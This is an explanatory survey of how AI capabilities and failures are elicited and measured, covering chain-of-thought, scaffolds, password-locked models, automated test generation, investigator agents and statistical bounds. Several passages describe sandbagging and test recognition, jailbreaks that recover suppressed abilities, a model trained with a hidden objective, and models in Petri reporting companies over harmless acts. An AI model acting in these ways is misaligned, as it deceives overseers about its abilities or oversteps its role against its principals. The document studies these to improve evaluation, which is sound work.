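A model can fail a test of something it can do for several reasons, including too few attempts. Suppose a tester asks a model to find the security flaw in a program and gets a useless answer. The model may be unable to find such flaws. But it may also have misread the request as one for general advice, its safety training may have made it unhelpful about security, or it may have needed to run the program and had no way to.

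The score alone doesn't show which of these happened. Anwar and colleagues say that safety training often suppresses an ability without removing it. People can sometimes bring a suppressed ability back with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the training.

A tester can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. Clearer instructions or worked examples should help a model that misunderstood the task, further training should help if safety training suppressed the ability, and tools or more tokens should help a model that lacked them. If a change works, the tester knows that the model had the ability and roughly what was blocking it. If none works, the model may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the right change.

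The change must not supply the ability being tested. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and that a reasonable prompt doesn't supply the ability. For example, a tester who wants to find out whether a model can translate French words can fairly ask it to imitate a professional translator, but can't paste a French dictionary into the prompt.

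Small details of a prompt can also lower a score, including some that few test designers would think to check. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

The best-known case of a new prompt revealing an ability is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to work through a problem step by step before answering. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so if it has to answer at once, it must do all the working before the answer begins. If it writes out the steps first, each step can use the results of earlier ones. Abreu and colleagues' model, for example, combined invented facts far more reliably when it wrote out the middle step.

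Testers had also missed existing abilities in much larger models. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, recall that language models did poorly on several tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, until other researchers used chain-of-thought prompts and got big improvements on all of those tasks. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that the models already had the competence and that the first prompts had failed to bring it out.

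Chain-of-thought prompting usually helps large models more than small ones, so someone who tried it on a small model might have decided it was useless. Developers now train models such as o1 to write a chain of thought unprompted, so testers no longer need to know to ask for one.

### How much elicitation changes results

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compared chain-of-thought prompting with other ways of improving a finished model. Ten points on one benchmark may be a bigger improvement than ten points on another, so the paper converted each gain into a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a developer would need to get the same improvement.

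For example, researchers trained Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat the far larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3's training took about 20 times as much computation, so the tools improved Toolformer's results on these tests more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each answer |
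|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | over 9 on many benchmarks | about 10 times higher |
| Web browser | over 13 on one set of questions | unchanged |
| Agent that gives subtasks to copies of itself | over 10 on one coding benchmark | about 80 times higher |
| 100 answers, with a trained verifier choosing one | over 26 on one mathematics benchmark | about 200 times higher |

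Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's experiments and don't have high confidence in any single one. The gains also tend to be narrower than those from more training. For example, a calculator won't improve a model's essays. Some of the changes also add something new, such as a browser that supplies facts the model never learned. That matters to anyone studying what training put into the model, but less to a safety tester, because a criminal can use a browser too.

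More recent results also show that some models' scores depend heavily on the scaffold, the program that organises how a model plans, uses tools and checks its work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each with three scaffolds, on questions that require browsing the web and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's scores with its best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's differed by only 6. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results didn't support this.

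The 28-point difference leaves out attempts that a software fault may have spoiled. It falls to 14 points if those attempts are included and any that didn't finish are counted as wrong. One scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may account for part of the difference. But a difference of this size isn't unusual. Starace cites an earlier comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

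Testers can also miss an ability by stopping a model too soon. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than testers usually allow. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points to the average score on FrontierMath, and raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro was only 0.3 points, but testers already allow up to about 16 million tokens there. The FrontierMath result is the least certain of the three because it comes from 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models.

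On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while the newer ones mostly kept improving as the budget grew. A low fixed limit can therefore hide more of a new model's ability than of an old one's, and make progress look slower than it is. On 71 hacking challenges, all ten models the institute tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Even this large budget didn't reveal the upper limit of their ability, which is what safety testers most want to know on tasks like these.

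### Repeated attempts

A model that succeeds only occasionally can look incapable in a short test. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Suppose *p*, the chance of success on each attempt, is 2%. A tester who makes five attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing a success, while a user who makes 100 attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>).

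A model that solves 2% of a set of 100 tasks on average won't necessarily solve most of them if it gets more attempts. If it has a 2% chance on each task, 100 attempts at every task would solve about 87 of them. But if it always solves the same two tasks and never solves the others, 100 attempts would still solve only two. To tell these cases apart, testers have to run each task many times and look at the results task by task.

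Attempts at a single task may not be independent. A model may misread the question the same way every time, or give nearly the same answer because the temperature is low. A model that can see its earlier attempts may learn from them or keep repeating them. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when another model judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent.

Repeated attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one worked. If a model has a 2% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, 100 attempts will produce about two right answers and 98 wrong ones. A checker that accepts every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones would accept about two right answers and ten wrong ones, so more than 80% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

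McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a reliable checker helps by letting models submit up to 999 answers to a question. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points without it. A user would gain less than 9.3 points, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any submission was right. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, models reached good answers and then replaced them with worse ones.

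Some harmful tasks let an attacker reliably check whether an attempt worked. For example, a hacker knows at once whether a password works, but may not get many attempts. If each guess has a 2% chance of being right and the account locks after three wrong guesses, the hacker has only about a 6% chance of getting in.

### Planting an ability and trying to recover it

Evaluators usually can't tell how well their elicitation methods work, because they don't know which abilities they have missed. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to hide known abilities. Each model learned to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The researchers then tried to recover the strong performance without the password.

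The main experiments covered programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining what was wrong with code. For programming, the researchers trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters to imitate a model with 1 billion unless it was given the password.

On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good answer was often enough to recover most of the lost performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out an ability that was already there. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Explanations of faulty code improved but never became as good as those the model gave with the password.

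Training on one group of mathematics problems also restored performance on the others, sometimes even when the researchers had locked each group with a different password. Training on a kind of task they hadn't locked worked less well.

Poor demonstrations restored only part of the ability. When trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama but often remained well below its own best. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities partly by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens the conclusions we can draw from such tests. The problem would be worse for an ability above the human range, because no person could write demonstrations good enough to bring it out fully.

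When nobody can write good answers but someone can recognise them, evaluators can use reinforcement learning. In one version, researchers had the model write 640 answers, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the model's performance on programming and on explaining faulty code. It worked less well on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that gave few right answers to reward. A model locked into producing random tokens didn't recover at all.

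Abilities that nobody planted may be harder to recover. The strong behaviour may have stayed easy to reach because a password is a simple rule and the researchers had only just trained the behaviour into the model. They also found that very small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to recover as those locked afterwards. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that researchers can learn little about ordinary capable models from a model with a planted behaviour if the planting damaged its general abilities.

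### Abilities that appear before prompts can reach them

Ordinary prompts can also fail to bring out an ability that nobody has hidden. Park and colleagues saw this while training small image-generating models. The training pictures showed large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. The researchers asked for a small blue circle, which the models had never seen. With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 steps, and the others failed.

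The researchers also tried two unusual ways of asking. In one, they changed the numbers inside the network that represented the request, to strengthen the part that stood for blue. In the other, they asked for a stronger blue than the one in the training data. Both methods worked in every run from about 6,000 steps onward.

Neither method worked much before that point, which suggests that the model, not the researchers, was producing the circles. The researchers also put the part of a finished model that processes requests into earlier versions of the same model. With this change, ordinary prompts began to work at about the same point as the unusual ones. So the model seems to have learned to draw small blue circles before it learned to connect the request with the drawing.

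In a test on photographs of celebrities, researchers asked an image model for pictures of women wearing hats, a combination missing from its training data. From around 500,000 training steps, the model began to produce the right pictures when researchers made changes inside the network, but ordinary prompts still failed after 2 million steps.

Park and colleagues hypothesize that generative models in general acquire abilities this way. Their evidence comes from image models and very simple concepts, so it doesn't show how often this happens in language models. They also knew which ability to look for and could change the network directly. Outside testers often can't change the network because, as Anwar and colleagues note, companies offer the most capable models only as an online service.

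### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Test results are misleading if the model then behaves differently than it would in ordinary use. One possibility is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. Greenblatt and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. A developer could train a model to hide abilities from inspectors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. Or a powerful model with harmful aims could recognise a test and deliberately do badly to seem safe.

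Better prompts may not help with sandbagging, because the model may already understand the request. Fine-tuning is more likely to work, since it changes the model itself. But reinforcement learning can only reward good answers the model produces, and a model that never made a real attempt wouldn't produce any. The password experiments are only modest evidence about sandbagging, because a locked model follows a fixed rule, while a sandbagging model might respond to the situation in more complicated ways.

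### What an evaluator can claim after a negative result

When a model fails a test, the evaluator can say that it failed with the prompts, tools, tokens and number of attempts it was given. The evaluator can also put an upper limit on the model's success rate under those conditions. If *n* independent attempts at the same task all fail, the chance of success per attempt is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, so 100 failures give a limit of about 3%.

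At a 3% success rate per attempt, another 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. So 100 failures don't show that a persistent attacker would fail, even with the same prompts and tools.

The evaluator needs more evidence to say what the model would do under better conditions. The case that the model lacks an ability is stronger if its score stopped rising well before the token limit and fine-tuning on good demonstrations didn't help. It is stronger still if the same methods recovered an ability that the evaluators had planted in a similar model, because that shows the methods can find an ability when it exists.

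None of this would prove that the model lacks the ability, but it can support the narrower claim that people with no more skill, money or time than the evaluators would probably fail to elicit it too.

That claim may not stay true, because someone may discover another technique as useful as chain-of-thought prompting after the model is in use. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest that developers leave a safety buffer by starting protective measures while a model still tests below the level they consider dangerous. The right size for the buffer is hard to know, because better elicitation added less than one point in some of these comparisons and nearly thirty in others, and nobody can measure the effect of a technique that doesn't exist yet.

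## How do evaluators look for abilities and failures nobody thought to test?

Better elicitation helps only evaluators who already know which ability to look for, and most safety tests start from a list of abilities to check. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum on how its members test new models, describes the usual procedure. Developers first name the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use a chemical weapon, and then test whether a model has any of them.

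For less advanced models, a comparison with an older model is often enough. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model that developers already consider safe, they may conclude that its biological risk is acceptable. But the benchmarks can't detect an ability that nobody wrote questions for. The Frontier Model Forum says that a model with a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need separate tests even if its benchmark scores are lower, but this only helps if somebody notices the new ability first.

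*AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, compares evaluators to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are. After a model is released, users find the abilities and failures that evaluators missed. Evaluators have tried to find more of these before release by searching more widely, and there are statistical methods for estimating how much they have missed.

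### Asking one model to invent tests for another

People often explore a new model by trying whatever comes to mind. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, gave this job to a model. In their method, a "scientist" model invents tests and a "subject" model takes them. GPT-4o filled both roles in their main experiment.

The search starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating the words "Hello, world!". Each round can add one new kind of task:

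1. The scientist reads some of the archive and writes a new kind of task as a short computer program. The program contains two examples of the task, instructions for the subject and a way to mark the answers.
2. The subject tries the task, and the scientist sees the result. It can then correct mistakes in the program or change the difficulty, up to five times.
3. Software finds the five most similar tasks in the archive. GPT-4o compares them with the new task and decides whether it is "interestingly new". If not, the scientist drops it.
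4. The subject makes five attempts, writing out its reasoning each time, and passes if at least 60% of them succeed. If a program can't mark the answer, as with a short story, GPT-4o marks it.
5. The task goes into the archive as an ability or a failure, and the next round begins.

After 5,000 rounds, the archive held 1,330 new kinds of task in 25 groups, from recipes to legal drafting. The search cost $450, or about 34 cents for each task kept, which is far cheaper than paying a person to write one. Lu and colleagues report about 10 cents a task because they count all 5,000 rounds.

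GPT-4o failed some surprisingly simple tasks. When the scientist asked it to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, it answered 10 instead of 12. Its success rate across task groups ranged from 55% on advanced mathematics to 100% on several kinds of writing, including legal drafting and dialogue.

The method can also find failures that couldn't have been described in the scientist model's training data. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, before Meta released Llama 3. With a small Llama 3 model as the subject, GPT-4o generated a logic puzzle that made Llama repeat the same few deductions until it ran out of tokens.

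To check the results, Lu and colleagues hired people who had experience with language models. These people judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic marking agreed with theirs fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of answers marked right that really were right, with recall *R*, the share of right answers that the judge marked right:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

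A lenient judge can get a high ordinary F1 score when most answers are right. If 80% of answers are right, a judge that passes every answer has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. Lu and colleagues describe their scores as balanced between right and wrong answers, which should prevent this, though their judge leaned slightly towards passing wrong answers.

### What the proposing model can't see

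The judge was least reliable on the hardest tasks, where an evaluator looking for unusual abilities most needs it. Its agreement with people dropped on tasks they rated "very difficult". According to the people, GPT-4o's success rate fell steeply as tasks got harder, but the judge found almost no change. The people may have been wrong about some hard tasks too, since they had only two minutes for each. Still, it seems unlikely that GPT-4o was as good at very difficult tasks as at easy ones.

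One of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight has the same problem. The task gave the front, side and top views of an object and asked for a description. In the front view, a triangle 3 units high sits on a square 4 units high, so the object is 7 units tall. In the side view, it is 5 units tall. No object fits both views, but GPT-4o described a square pyramid and passed.

They also highlight GPT-4o's success on a logic puzzle about five neighbours, which they call a new variant of Einstein's riddle. The version in their appendix has the same 15 clues as the best-known published form, so GPT-4o may have remembered the answer. This makes its success poor evidence of unexpected reasoning ability.

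The search can find only the tasks its scientist proposes, and different scientists propose different tasks. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the scientist and GPT-4o was still the subject, the search kept 2,873 tasks in 46 groups. These covered most of the areas GPT-4o had covered as scientist and added many tasks it had not proposed, such as designing a language for creatures that navigate by echo. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientists.

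Using several models helps less if they share blind spots. They all learned their ideas of what counts as a task from human text. They can combine those ideas in new ways, but an ability that people have no concept of is hard to propose and hard to write a rubric for.

About 20% of GPT-4o's proposals still counted as new at the end of the 5,000 rounds, so the archive was far from complete. But that figure depends on what the novelty filter accepts as well as on what GPT-4o can do. Nine of the 46 groups from Claude's search have "quantum" in their names, including quantum-inspired music and quantum-inspired storytelling. A scientist model can keep producing new combinations like these for a long time without revealing much about the model it is testing.

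In a smaller test, three separate searches of 500 rounds found broadly similar tasks. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method gives a stable picture of a model. We would also expect this result if the same scientist model proposed similar tasks each time.

Lu and colleagues still had to pick out the important results by hand, because their participants called about 37% of the results surprising, too many to be useful. GPT-4o's predictions of what would surprise people were no better.

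### Choosing the most informative test

In active learning, an evaluator chooses the test they expect to learn the most from, rather than one that looks new. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) applied this method to a map of mathematical skills. The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini divide mathematics into 10 areas and 78 skills, such as solving linear equations, and write 8,529 tasks, about 109 for each skill.

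Software placed each skill on the map based on its description, so that skills with similar descriptions were close together. A statistical method called a Gaussian process then used the scores on tested skills to predict scores on untested ones. For every point on the map, it gave an expected score and an estimate of its uncertainty.

Suppose every skill has an expected score of 60% before testing, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Two neighbouring skills have a correlation of 0.9, and the model scores 30% on one of them. The expected score on the other falls by 0.9 × 30 points, to 33%, and its standard deviation falls to 15 × √(1 − 0.9²), or about 6.5 points. For a distant skill with a correlation of 0.1, the expected score falls to 57%, and the standard deviation stays close to 15. The evaluator would now learn more by testing the distant skill than the neighbour.

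Afkanpour and colleagues compared two rules for choosing which skill to test next. One picks the skill with the most uncertain score, and the other picks the skill whose result would most reduce uncertainty across the rest of the map. On scores from OpenAI's o3-mini, the second rule reduced uncertainty faster, but the two rules predicted scores on untested skills about equally well.

Both rules assume that a model does about equally well on similar skills, so an evaluator who follows them can miss the oddest failures. For example, ciphers with shifts of 2 and 3 would be neighbours on the map, so an evaluator who had seen GPT-4 do well with a shift of 3 would test something else and miss its failure with a shift of 2. Active learning is therefore better at finding broad areas of weakness than isolated failures.

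In this experiment, active learning also couldn't discover any skill beyond the 78 that o4-mini had listed beforehand. Afkanpour and colleagues hope to have a model invent new skills during the search. They suggest using several models to write and check the tasks, because the mistakes and biases of a single model can affect the whole evaluation.

o4-mini correctly solved 172 of 180 tasks that were checked by hand. In its separate role as checker, it rejected 14 of those 172, along with seven of the eight it had got wrong. The tasks that remained were nearly all sound, but the checker had discarded twice as many good tasks as bad ones. If the good tasks it rejected were mostly unusual, the check would make the search less likely to find anything unexpected.

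### Searching for failures

An evaluator who mainly wants to find failures can direct the search towards them. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, used a Gaussian process to predict which questions a model would get wrong, based on similar questions and the results of other models. The search considers a question *x* only if

μ(*x*) + βσ(*x*) ≥ λ.

Here μ(*x*) is the predicted chance of failure, σ(*x*) is the uncertainty of that prediction, λ is the threshold for a likely failure, and β sets how much that uncertainty counts toward meeting the threshold. The search picks the most uncertain of the questions that qualify.

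Google's Gemini 3 Pro then reads the chosen questions, looks for what they have in common and writes a harder one. Without further guidance, it tends to copy their subject matter too, so problems about counting apples lead to more problems about counting apples. In one version of the method, the researchers therefore give it a topic for each new question.

The table compares this version with simply asking Gemini 3 Pro to write questions. It shows the share of questions that each model failed.

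| Model tested | Everyday reasoning, guided | Everyday reasoning, unguided | School mathematics, guided | School mathematics, unguided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 20.5% | 57.4% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 44.2% | 15.2% | 42.5% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.0% | 30.3% | 20.7% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24.6% | 8.3% | 20.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 | 18.9% | 5.1% | 16.8% | 3.2% |

For most of the models, guidance made failures about three to five times as common. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash on everyday reasoning, where guidance hardly helped and another version of the guided search found fewer failures than the unguided search. But the failures from the unguided search were much more alike, so some were probably near-repeats.

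Huang and colleagues also checked 80 questions by hand and found that Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote them, had answered eight incorrectly. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer on five of those eight. An evaluator who used Gemini 3 Pro's answers as the key would have marked these five as correct, so errors that models share do hide failures, at least between two models from the same company.

The reverse mistake was rarer. On one of the eight questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right answer with faulty reasoning, and scoring by the key would have counted it as a failure. Huang and colleagues conclude that the real failure rate is higher than they measured. The sample supports this but is small.

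One way to reduce the problem is to have models from two companies write the answer key. *Differences That Matter* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 for this, and people check the questions on which the two disagree. This catches a mistake that only one model makes, but a mistake they share still goes into the key.

Knowing what failures have in common can let a developer fix one cause instead of hundreds of separate mistakes. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a search that groups failures into recurring types. Like the search in a chess program, it concentrates on lines of questioning that have produced failures while still trying neglected ones.

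### Investigator models

Some evaluators use an investigator, a model that writes prompts or holds whole conversations to bring out a particular behaviour in another model. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) at Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, trained investigators by rewarding prompts that made the behaviour likely. The investigators found a prompt that made the target model comply with each harmful request in a sample from a standard test.

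Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, uses prompting instead of special training. An evaluator writes a short instruction, such as one to test how the model reacts to evidence of fraud at work. An auditor model then plays the user, invents the company's emails and tools, and keeps the conversation going, while another model scores the transcript for worrying behaviour. Anthropic first ran it on 14 models with 111 instructions. Some models tried to report companies for plainly harmless things, such as putting sugar in sweets.

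Bloom, a related Anthropic tool, takes a description of one behaviour and writes many varied situations in which that behaviour might appear. Anthropic tested it on ten versions of a model, each instructed to behave oddly in a different way. Bloom's scores separated nine from the ordinary model.

Investigators are good at finding unexpected ways to trigger a behaviour, but less suited to finding a behaviour nobody has thought of, because someone usually has to describe the target first. Petri searches more widely and may turn up other behaviours, but its auditor and judge can still miss whatever they don't recognise as worrying.

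### Public contests and records of real use

A public contest brings in ideas from people who don't know what the evaluators plan to test. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran in 2022 and 2023, offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11.

In one winning entry, models had to finish a famous saying with an unusual word. Larger models had memorized the saying better and were more likely to give the usual ending, a kind of mistake that follows from predicting text. Most evaluators had assumed that larger models would be better at nearly everything, so they had little reason to look for tasks on which they did worse.

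The contest found real weaknesses, but it did not show that they would last. When researchers at Google tried larger models on the 11 tasks, performance still got steadily worse with size on only four. On six, it fell at first and then recovered.

After release, developers can look at what people do with a model. According to Centre for Future Generations, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that developers can discover some of a model's abilities only after releasing it to a million people. But a developer can't read a million people's conversations, and most users wouldn't want it to.

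Anthropic's Clio deals with both problems by having a model summarise each conversation without private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and another model names the groups. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested the system on invented conversations with known topics, and it recovered the right topics about 94% of the time. On real conversations, it helped Anthropic find a network of accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines.

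This method can find uses that no evaluator would have proposed, but only once they are happening. It also works best for common uses. To protect privacy, Clio leaves out groups with too few people in them, so it would miss a dangerous discovery made by a single person. Knowing the topic of a conversation also gives evaluators little evidence of whether the model did the task well. A group of conversations about tax law may be full of wrong answers that the users didn't notice.

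### Comparing models from the inside

All the searches described so far judge a model by its behavior. Researchers can also compare the insides of two models, usually one from before a stage of training and one from after it. The comparison may reveal something that training added, even when no test has brought it out.

To do this, researchers describe the network's activity as a combination of features, patterns that each tend to appear with a particular idea, such as a refusal or a place name. A method called a crosscoder learns one list of features for both models. It approximates their activity on the same text as

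*a*<sub>1</sub> ≈ Σ *f*<sub>*i*</sub>*d*<sub>*i*,1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> ≈ Σ *f*<sub>*i*</sub>*d*<sub>*i*,2</sub>,

where *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is how active feature *i* is, and *d*<sub>*i*,1</sub> and *d*<sub>*i*,2</sub> are the patterns it stands for in each model. If *d*<sub>*i*,1</sub> is almost zero and *d*<sub>*i*,2</sub> is not, the feature seems to be new in the second model. A researcher then reads the texts on which it is most active and tries to work out what it does.

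Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used this method to compare models before and after training for conversation. They found new features for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. They also found that the usual version of the method often labels features as new when they are not. It is penalised for using many features, so it may set a feature's pattern in the original model to zero even though that model has the feature too. A different penalty greatly reduced the problem.

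Even a low false-positive rate can take up most of a researcher's time. Suppose a crosscoder learns 50,000 features, of which 20 are new, and wrongly marks 1% of the rest as new. The researcher then has about 520 leads to test, and about 500 of them are false. Testing each lead means strengthening or weakening the feature and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

There is some evidence that studying a model's network and training data can reveal what conversation with it doesn't. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with the hidden aim of pleasing the systems that score models' answers, even where those systems were known to be mistaken. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could study the network and its training data found the aim, while the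 fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

This was one model with a planted aim, and the successful teams had the training data as well as the network. So the result doesn't show how much the internal methods contributed, or how well they would find something nobody had planted. These teams also knew there was something to find, while an evaluator of an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is.

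### What can evaluators say about behaviour they haven't seen?

The Centre for Future Generations points out that a hundred honest answers don't prove that a model can't lie. But if the tests are a random sample of the situations that matter, evaluators can use those answers to estimate an upper limit on how often the model lies.

This is the same limit of about 3/*n* that applies to repeated failed attempts at a task. It is the rate *p* at which the chance of seeing no cases in *n* independent trials is only 5%:

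(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the statistical rule of three, an evaluator who sees no cases of a behavior in 3,000 trials can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 0.1%. But people may use a popular model 10 million times in a day, and a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 cases. To lower the limit on the rate to one case in 10 million uses, the evaluator would need about 30 million trials without a case.

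The limit also applies to only one behaviour at a time. Suppose a model has 100 rare faults, each appearing in 0.1% of trials. Each has a 5% chance of not appearing in 3,000 trials, so on average the evaluator would miss five of them. The judge must also recognise a fault when it appears, which is doubtful if nobody has described that fault before.

### Estimating how many kinds of failure remain

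Good–Turing estimation, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, deals with kinds of behaviour that nobody has listed. It uses the kinds that testers have seen exactly once. If there are many of these, there are probably many more that the testers have just missed. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly

*n*<sub>1</sub>/*n*,

where *n* is the number of observations and *n*<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds seen once.

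Suppose testers sort 1,000 failures by cause and find that 60 causes appear once and 20 appear twice. The chance that the next failure has a new cause is about 60/1,000, or 6%. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough minimum for the number of causes still unseen, *n*<sub>1</sub>²/(2*n*<sub>2</sub>), where *n*<sub>1</sub> is the number of causes seen once and *n*<sub>2</sub> is the number seen twice. In this example, the minimum is 60²/(2 × 20), or 90.

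Testers can roughly estimate how many causes of failure they haven't seen, but not what those causes are. The 90 unseen causes could be harmless or could include the model's worst fault. The estimate also depends on how finely the testers divide the causes. If they treated every misspelled name as a separate cause, the estimate would be huge.

At the end of GPT-4o's search, 20% of proposals were still new, but we can't use that figure to estimate what share of GPT-4o's abilities the search had missed. A Good–Turing estimate of that share would require random observations, whereas Lu and colleagues told the scientist model to propose something different each time.

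### Forecasting rare behaviour

When a model never misbehaves in a test, evaluators can learn more by measuring how close it came. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each prompt produces a particular bad answer, even when that answer never appears. This probability is tiny for most prompts but much higher for a few. They use the spread of the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest probability among many more prompts.

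For example, suppose a test of 1,000 prompts gives the first three rows of this table:

| Share of prompts | Probability of the bad answer is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10<sup>−12</sup> |
| 1 in 100 | 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10<sup>−3</sup> |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 10<sup>−1.5</sup>, or about 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 10<sup>−0.75</sup>, or about 18% |

Each time the prompts become ten times rarer, the exponent halves. On a graph of the logarithm of the share of prompts against −log(−log *p*), where *p* is the probability of the bad answer, these points lie on a straight line. Extending the line gives the last two rows. The evaluator probably would not have seen the bad answer in the test, but can predict that one user prompt in 100,000 will have about an 18% chance of producing it.

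Jones and colleagues found that these forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry. This is much better than the rule of three, which treats a prompt that nearly produced the bad answer the same as one that came nowhere near. But the evaluator has to choose the bad answer in advance and estimate its probability, and the trend might change beyond the tested range.

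### When tests don't resemble use

The rule of three, Good–Turing estimation and these forecasts all assume that the tests resemble real use. *Generalizable Capability Evaluation* defines a capability relative to a family of tasks, written *C*<sub>*T*</sub>(*f*) for a model *f* and a family *T*. An evaluator estimates this quantity from a limited number of questions. If people use the model for a different family of tasks, the evaluator has estimated the wrong quantity, and more questions of the same kind won't help.

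Suppose an evaluator runs 3,000 ordinary conversations and sees no serious faults. After release, 1% of uses involve giving the model control of a computer, and in those it makes a serious mistake 5% of the time. Over 10 million uses, that is 5,000 serious mistakes. The test result was accurate for ordinary conversations but provided no evidence about how the model behaves when it controls a computer.

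Evaluators can make tests more realistic by drawing them from records of how people used earlier models, and by testing rare but risky uses separately so that common ones don't obscure them. These records help less with new abilities, which nobody could use before. They are also a poor guide to attackers, who will look for prompts the evaluators didn't try. And if a model can distinguish a test from real use, even a perfect copy of past conversations may not show how it behaves after release.

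## Which abilities and failures have come as surprises, and how were they found?

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) defines a surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what someone expected. The expectation may come from intuition, experience or theory, so a result that surprises the public may not surprise specialists. To learn from a past surprise, we need to know which tests already existed, what they led people to expect, and who noticed the expectation was wrong.

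### Learning a task from a few examples

In 2019, developers usually had to fine-tune a language model on thousands of examples to teach it a new task. OpenAI tested GPT-2 without this step, and the model correctly answered only about 4% of Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google.

Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI then tested GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It answered about 15% of the questions correctly when they simply asked, and about 30% when they put solved examples in the prompt. Researchers call learning a task from the prompt, without further training, in-context learning.

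GPT-3 could also do arithmetic. A version with 13 billion parameters solved two-digit additions and subtractions about half the time. The full model almost always solved them, and it got about 80% of three-digit additions right. It probably hadn't memorised the answers, because the researchers found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions in the training data.

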